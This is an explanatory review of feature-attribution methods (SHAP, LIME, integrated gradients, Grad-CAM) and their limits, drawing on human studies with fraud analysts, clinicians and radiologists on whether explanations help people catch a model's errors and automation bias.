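The proof that Shapley values are unique assumes that the output is already defined for every choice of which features are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP has to fill them in, and there are two common ways to do this.

Suppose a model outputs the value of x₁, and a second input, x₂, always equals x₁. Each input averages 4 across patients, and one patient has a value of 10 for both. The two conventions give different expected outputs for this patient when only x₂ is known. The conditional convention considers only patients with x₂ = 10. They all have x₁ = 10 too, so the expected output is 10. The marginal convention keeps x₂ = 10 but draws x₁ from all patients, as if the two inputs were unrelated, so the expected output is 4.

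| Features known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only x₁ | 10 | 10 |
| Only x₂ | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Credit to x₁ | 3 | 6 |
| Credit to x₂ | 3 | 0 |

The conditional convention measures how much knowing a feature's value helps predict the output. Knowing x₂ helps as much as knowing x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. The marginal convention measures how much the output depends on the value entered for each feature. Changing x₂ alone has no effect, so it gets no credit.

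A supervisor looking for shortcuts usually needs to know which inputs the model uses. Suppose a model used the severity of patients' injuries but not the name of their hospital. The conditional convention would still give the name some credit, because injuries are more severe at the trauma centre, and the supervisor might reject a sound model. The conditional convention is more informative if the supervisor wants to know whether patients from one hospital tend to get higher scores, whatever the reason.

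The marginal convention has its own weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, suppose a model computes x₁ + 5 × (x₁ − x₂). The two inputs are equal for every real patient, so its output is always the same as the first model's. Yet the marginal convention explains a difference of 6 by giving x₁ a credit of 36 and x₂ a credit of −30. These credits correctly describe how the formula would respond to unequal inputs, but the anaesthetist's patients never have them.

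Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional convention, then suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the marginal convention. Prescience also uses the marginal convention. Medical data contains many closely related features, such as systolic and mean blood pressure or two measures of kidney function. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP may divide the credit between such features arbitrarily. An explanation should therefore state which convention it uses, since the two can rank features differently for the same model and patient.

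### Predicting how the output would change

An anaesthetist may also want to know how the predicted risk would change if a reading changed. Shapley values can be a poor guide to this even when people find them natural. Lundberg and Lee told volunteers about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. When the volunteers divided credit for the score of a patient with both symptoms, their answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME. SHAP gives the fever +1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second, yet the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 if the fever went away.

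*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The results apply to attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a comparison population. The methods must also be linear in the limited sense that, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

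The theorems also assume that some of the comparison population lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about. They further assume that, for any behavior within that range, the possible models include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

To see how the proof works, suppose the predicted risk depends on a single input, a ventilator setting, which is 15 for the current patient. The setting is 10 for half of the comparison patients and 20 for the other half.

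| Setting | 10 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model 1 | 4% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| Risk in model 2 | 4% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 4% |

Both models give this patient a risk of 10% and the comparison patients an average of 4%, so the setting's attribution is +6 points in both. But a slightly higher setting raises the risk in model 1 and lowers it in model 2, so the attribution doesn't show whether raising or lowering the setting would reduce the risk.

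Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any attribution and any two kinds of nearby behaviour. Suppose a user has a rule for judging from the attribution whether a model has some behaviour, for example whether its output changes at all when a feature changes. Let D be the lowest detection rate among models that have the behaviour, and F the highest false alarm rate among models that lack it. Then

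D ≤ F

and a coin flip achieves D = F. A rule that is sure to catch at least 90% of cases for every model with the behaviour will raise false alarms at least 90% of the time for some model without it. Somebody who wants to conceal what a model relies on can also make its attributions mislead.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work well for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output would move when a feature changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method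 did on images.

Part of the poor result on direction may come from how the test read the attributions. It took a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. But in a linear model, when features are independent, the SHAP value is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If each unit of body mass index adds two points to a risk score and the average index is 28, a patient with an index of 25 gets an attribution of −6, even though a higher index would raise the score. A careful user could correct for this by checking whether the patient is above or below average. Integrated gradients did better when the reference input had every feature at its minimum, which rules out this confusion. The theorem holds however users interpret the attribution, since it covers every possible rule.

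The tests also used neural networks, while Prescience is built from trees. Trees can easily produce rising and falling sections like those in the example, so there is little reason to think they avoid the problem, but the size of the errors could differ.

There are several ways around the theorem. One is to use a model simple enough for the attributions to determine its behaviour, such as a linear one. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. For larger ones, the user can change the input and run the model again. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, n random trials within a range δ detect a change of size ε with a probability of at least

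1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five trials give a detection rate of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features would need about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%.

Prescience could therefore show an anaesthetist how tidal volume affects the score by running again with a few other values, without using SHAP. The results would still describe the model's output, not how the patient would respond to the change.

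Another approach keeps the attributions but adds information about their limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding to a SHAP chart the largest and smallest change in the prediction when one feature varies. In one of its medical examples, this range is so wide that a doctor could learn nothing useful from the chart about how the prediction behaves. The SHAP values alone would not have revealed this problem.

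*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. This suits medical data, where several readings often reflect the same condition. But the difficulty then becomes choosing the groups, and the anaesthetist cannot tell from a group's score which reading to act on.

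### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They prove that, for some predictions of some classifiers, an irrelevant feature gets more importance than a relevant one. They define relevance logically, using sufficient sets of features, whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

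A hypothetical system gives each patient a priority level. Every patient with sign A gets level 1. Patients without A get level 0 if they have sign B and level 4 if they do not. The four combinations of A and B are equally common, so the average level is 1.5.

For a patient with both signs, only A is relevant, because it guarantees level 1 whether or not B is present. But the Shapley values are 0 for A and −0.5 for B, because they average each sign's effect over the two orders in which the signs can become known. If A becomes known first, it lowers the expected level from 1.5 to 1, and B then changes nothing. If B becomes known first, it lowers the expected level from 1.5 to 0.5, and A then raises it to 1. A's two effects cancel out, while B's average −0.5.

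Whether this is an error depends on the question. The result is defensible if the question is why this patient's level is below average, because SHAP compares the patient with the whole population, and B determines the level of everyone without A. But it is wrong as an account of which signs fixed this patient's level, and that may well be what a doctor looking at a chart of the most important features wants to know. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) conclude that if the ranking can be wrong, people should not trust Shapley values for explanation, and they are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis. That conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that such cases exist but not how common they are in real medical models.

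Shapley's rule can avoid the objection if it divides a different quantity. Let v(S) be 1 when the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, A then gets all the credit and B gets none. *The Explanation Game* (2025) continued the dispute over Shapley values, much of which concerns which quantity to divide. Guarantees take a lot of computation to check, however, because they must hold for every possible value of the remaining features. Huang and Marques-Silva think efficient algorithms for rigorous attributions are unlikely to exist even for some restricted classes of classifiers.

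## Fraud analysts given LIME and SHAP explanations

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts included cases with a score but no explanation. Unlike the test of Prescience, they could therefore separate the effect of explanations from that of the score.

The analysts checked payments for an online retailer. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, gave each payment a fraud score. The retailer's system approved payments with low scores and declined those with high scores. The analysts reviewed the rest, where the model was least certain.

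Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review 1,300 past payments of this kind. They saw only the transaction data for the first 200 and the data plus the score for the next 200. For the last 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and attributes each change in the score to the feature used at that step. Every explanation showed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

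| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

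The researchers had selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent, and guessing would therefore be 50% accurate. The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy almost to that level. With explanations, they seemed to regain much of the lost accuracy.

These differences in accuracy are uncertain. The 90% confidence intervals are about plus or minus six points for the figures based on 200 payments and five points for those based on 300. Jesus and colleagues counted p-values below 0.10 as significant, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. By that standard, showing the score significantly reduced accuracy (p = 0.08), but the gains from adding explanations were not significant. The evidence that the score saved time was stronger (p < 0.01), although some of the saving may have come from practice, because every analyst saw the data-only cases first.

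### A test closer to the analysts' work

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a new experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, who saw payments they had not reviewed before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, which matches the actual share among payments that analysts review. As in their normal work, the analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments.

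Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the explanation listed features chosen at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the IP address.

The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because errors differ in cost. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the weights they chose, it is

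regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The 4 is the sale plus future purchases worth three times as much. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the future purchases. Declining a legitimate $100 payment therefore costs $80, while approving a $100 fraud costs $300.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
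|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

Accuracy is misleading here because approving every payment would be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table, but would catch no fraud. The regret from approving every payment would be about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value.

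The score saved time and raised accuracy, but did not significantly reduce regret. The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, and escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2% when the analysts saw the score. That drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts still felt more confident with genuine explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They recognised the placebos as poor information and reported less confidence with them, but their decisions were about as good as with genuine explanations.

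The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and missed frauds account for most of the regret. The share of frauds caught was 11 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 points lower to 5 points higher, which is consistent with either serious harm or a small benefit.

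### Why the conclusions differ

Neither experiment established that explanations improve decisions once an analyst has the score, so their findings on explanations differ less than they first appear to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 accuracy gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

The share of fraud changes the ranking. If only 15% of payments had been fraudulent, and the analysts in 2021 had still caught the same proportion of frauds and declined the same proportion of legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have ranked above the data alone instead of below it.

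This calculation does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. Analysts used to seeing little fraud may have judged badly when half the payments were fraudulent. They also had more experience with the task by the second experiment, and the 2021 result may have been partly due to chance. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell from their results which change mattered most.

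Both experiments covered only payments that the model was unsure about, so they cannot show whether explanations help people catch its confident errors. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, which they would get at work. In interviews, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another said they checked each one carefully. The analysts suggested showing how reliable an explanation had been on earlier payments, and using the explanation to gather the relevant data on one screen.

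### Easier tests and their limits

Tests like these are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers related to explainability and found that only 128 included a human study.

Many human studies use a substitute for the real task, such as forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Fraud analysts already have the output and need to know whether it is right. Someone could correctly predict that a model will call a payment fraudulent without noticing that the payment is legitimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped people make decisions.

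Results from lay participants can mislead for a different reason. Someone who has never investigated fraud may learn from an explanation that a mismatch between billing and shipping addresses matters. A professional already knows this, so the explanation may only add reading time. Professionals, unlike lay participants, can also notice when an explanation conflicts with their experience.

Studies that recruit professionals also need to test their decisions, not just ask for their opinions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals rated SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions. They said the explanations gave them the language they needed to justify audit findings. That may help with paperwork, but the ratings do not show whether the professionals could tell justified alarms from false ones.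 The analysts in 2022 also gave explanations good ratings, but their decisions did not improve.

### When explanations disagree

The choice of attribution method also affects what a supervisor sees. In the 2021 experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared on average 53% of the six features they listed for a payment, LIME and SHAP shared 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. Two lists drawn at random from the model's 111 features would share about 5%, so the methods overlapped more than they would by chance, but an analyst could still get a very different explanation by switching methods.

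Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about such conflicts, and 21 had often encountered them. Because LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers differently, the interviewees compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output, rather than the numbers themselves. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures.

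Suppose two methods explain the same fraud score using five features. A plus sign means that the feature raised the score.

| Feature | Rank and sign, method A | Rank and sign, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1, + | 1, − |
| New address | 2, + | 4, + |
| Account age | 3, − | 2, − |
| Country | 4, + | 3, + |
| Time of day | 5, − | 5, − |

Four of the measures consider only the top k features, here the top three:

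- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both methods list. They share amount and account age, so it is 2/3, or 67%.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position. Only amount qualifies, which gives 33%.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position. Only account age qualifies, which also gives 33%.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, and no feature qualifies, so it is 0%.

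The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, in this case all five. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. They differ on two of the ten pairs (address with account age, and address with country), so it is 80%. Rank correlation uses the difference d between a feature's two ranks:

1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

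A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The same two explanations therefore agree well or not at all, depending on the measure. The conflicting signs matter most to an analyst who wants to know whether the amount is suspicious.

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. On a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Agreement on which features were in the top five was somewhat higher, but it cannot fall below 60% because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 10% on the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while methods that score individual pixels could disagree almost completely.

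Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Agreement between these two groups was poor. In a linear model, the first group gives a feature's weight w, and the second gives w times the feature's value x if the reference input is zero. The first group suits a supervisor who wants to know the effect of a small change, and the second suits one who wants to divide the output among the features.

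Practitioners seldom choose on this basis. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations. Participants often preferred a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when checking whether a model uses shortcuts, since an explanation that exposes one will probably look odd. Of the 14 participants who encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements and two suggested measures such as faithfulness.

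*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make the explanations less confusing for the supervisor, but methods that agree can still all be unfaithful to the model.

### Later tests and positive results

Testing explanation methods for faithfulness does not ensure that they help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. No version significantly improved their accuracy over seeing the model's score alone. Several increased their confidence, and standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations they found clear.

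The researchers see a risk of automation bias in higher confidence with unchanged accuracy. However, the results do not rule out a useful effect on accuracy. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time without explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional version puts their accuracy with explanations between 73% and 85%.

Results have been better where people can check an explanation at a glance. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments on visual inspection, one with factory workers who made 9,600 assessments. Adding heat maps to the AI outputs improved participants' performance. A worker can see whether the highlighted spot has a defect, but a fraud analyst who learns that the shipping address raised the score still has to find out whether the customer has moved.

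Guidance on where to look also helped in *ContextBuddy* (2025), which tested a tool that directs people investigating security alerts to relevant features. With one version, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The percentages are consistent with 13 participants judging four alerts each, and seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false alarms. A second version, which participants used last, did not improve accuracy.

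Lenders may get better decisions by changing loan officers' instructions instead of the display. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that people acting as loan officers overrode the AI more often when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

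## Clinicians shown explanations from a biased model

The fraud experiments left open whether explanations help people catch a model's confident errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models and showed half of the clinicians heat maps that revealed the bias.

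The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of real patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case. According to The Hospitalist, two vignettes came without AI, six came with a model's predictions and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

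Some predictions came from an ordinary, reasonably accurate model. Others came from biased models, one of which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. As Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in older patients. The clinicians were randomly assigned, with 226 seeing heat maps and 231 seeing only the predictions.

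| What clinicians saw | Change from 73% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points before rounding, a difference that was not statistically significant, Healthcare Dive reports. Most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

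A rough calculation, assuming that half of the six AI vignettes used a biased model, gives each change in the table a 95% margin of about ±2.5 to 2.7 points from sampling error alone, and the recovery a margin of about ±3 points. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every judgement as independent. The harm from the biased models is still clear, but the heat maps may have reduced it modestly or not at all.

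If the same effects occurred in practice, predictions without heat maps would reduce average accuracy once more than about 20% of them came from a biased model. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%.

Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. They may not have understood what a highlighted bone implied about the prediction. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the heat maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice the problem.

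### How gradients become a heat map

To make a heat map from gradients, software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score for one class, such as pneumonia, calculating how strongly each earlier value affects it. The result is one number per pixel:

gradient map = ∂S / ∂x

where S is the class score and x is the image. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, its gradient is 3.

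Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a coarser map. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a set of feature maps. Each is a small grid that records how strongly the network detected one pattern in each part of the image. The usual formula is

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ)

where Aₖ is a feature map and aₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. Suppose one feature map detects cloudy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.2, while another detects thin bone and has a weight of 1. A lung region with a cloudiness value of 5 gets 0.2 × 5 = 1 on the heat map, and a shoulder with a thin-bone value of 4 gets 4. The shoulder therefore looks brighter. But the map shows only the location, so a clinician has to guess whether the network reacted to the bone or to something else there.

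A third method, guided backpropagation, computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the ReLU neurons. This makes the picture look cleaner but discards some information about what the network computes.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a heat map method depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same map for a normally trained network as for one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, it is of little use for finding faults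 in what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network. A heat map that follows the shape of an organ may therefore look convincing without explaining the prediction.

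Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could make a method fail the test, because a trained network and a random one may both respond to a single object in the centre of a photograph. They therefore joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. Plain gradients passed too, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

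Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless method can get an excellent score. One of the measures of similarity between two maps, known as SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far the maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies, and C is a small constant. For two maps of random noise, σ_AB is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the noise appears highly sensitive to the model.

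A faithful method can also get a poor score. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, reversing the 2018 ranking.

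Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of these findings, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is too strong if a method fails the checks whenever its maps stay partly similar. Tests that alter the image have problems too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that their results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which class's confidence the researchers measure.

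### Automation bias and misplaced confidence

Unfaithful heat maps probably do not explain the 2023 result, because the maps did point to the wrong parts of the X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points even with this evidence of the model's bias on the screen. This fits automation bias, which, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (errors of omission).

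An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
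|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad advice may mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

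An explanation can raise confidence because looking for agreement is easier than looking for a fault. A heat map that highlights the lungs seems to support a prediction of pneumonia, but heart failure can affect the lungs too. To check the prediction properly, the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray and the other test results. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* supports this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, and could otherwise increase it. However, reports of the 2023 experiment do not cover how closely clinicians examined the heat maps, so they may have overlooked the warning, misunderstood it, or seen it and trusted the model anyway.

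### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. This approach takes more time because the person has to do the whole task for every case.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output does not remove the problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 student and qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave their own answer first, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and later the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when it was wrong, and not for students when an abnormality was present. Since everyone answered first, the study does not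 measure how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's output from the start.

Those radiographers also saw the AI's confidence, so displaying uncertainty did not fully protect them either. A percentage can be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% probability of pneumonia, and 900 of them have it. If 100 of the patients are over 80 and only 60 of those have pneumonia, 90% is far too high for the older group, but the display doesn't show this.

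A general warning may help with the lack of awareness found in 2023. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced the bias they acquired from it. This somewhat supports the AI Act's requirement that supervisors be aware of automation bias. But the samples and syndromes were invented, so participants had no relevant medical knowledge to check the AI's advice against.

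### Withholding doubtful predictions

A system can also show its predictions only when they are likely to be right and leave the person to decide the other cases alone. Researchers often assume that people then perform as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, again using patients with acute respiratory failure.

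Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For one group, the system replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the system also withheld:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
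| Unnecessary treatment (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, a statistically significant increase from 31%. Accuracy recovered only partly, although the remaining seven-point gap was not significant. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They add that missed treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

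Experience with such tools may reduce this effect. Missed treatment was 13 points above the baseline among clinicians who had never used one and two points above it among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older participants, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause.

The experiment favoured the method because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system hid every wrong prediction, and only about one in nine of the hidden predictions was correct. A real detector would miss some confident errors, just as the OOD scores missed dogs labelled as cats. Clinicians would then face the harm from those errors as well as the side effects of withholding predictions.

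### When people do catch the errors

Heat maps did help the factory workers in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Their median error rate was five times lower with heat maps than with predictions alone. Heat maps also improved performance in the paper's second experiment, on medical images. Experts can also resist wrong advice on familiar images. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection* is a 2025 study of children with brittle bones. On 86 occasions, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right on 76 of them. These figures exclude any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

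People can also perform better overall with an AI while still accepting its mistakes. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers' AUROC rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, but when the AI missed an abnormality, readers followed the AI in 70% of cases. A hospital that measured only average performance would not notice that readers were accepting these errors.

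Three radiologists in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also improved, from 96.7% to 99.9%, when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan a second time.

Similar difficulties occur outside medicine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with important consequences when they used the existing display, which was a long list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

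*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 2023 experiment to argue that developers should prioritize verification over explanation. The experiment is good evidence against relying on heat maps to help busy clinicians recognize a biased model. But it did not compare heat maps with a verification method, so it is not evidence that verification would have worked better.

### From vignettes to hospital wards

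Vignettes let researchers control when the AI is wrong, which would be unethical with real patients, but they leave out much of what happens in a hospital. A clinician filling in an online survey cannot examine the patient again or order another test, and no one is harmed by a wrong answer. Clinicians responsible for real patients might check the AI's output more carefully, though fatigue and time pressure might make them check it less.

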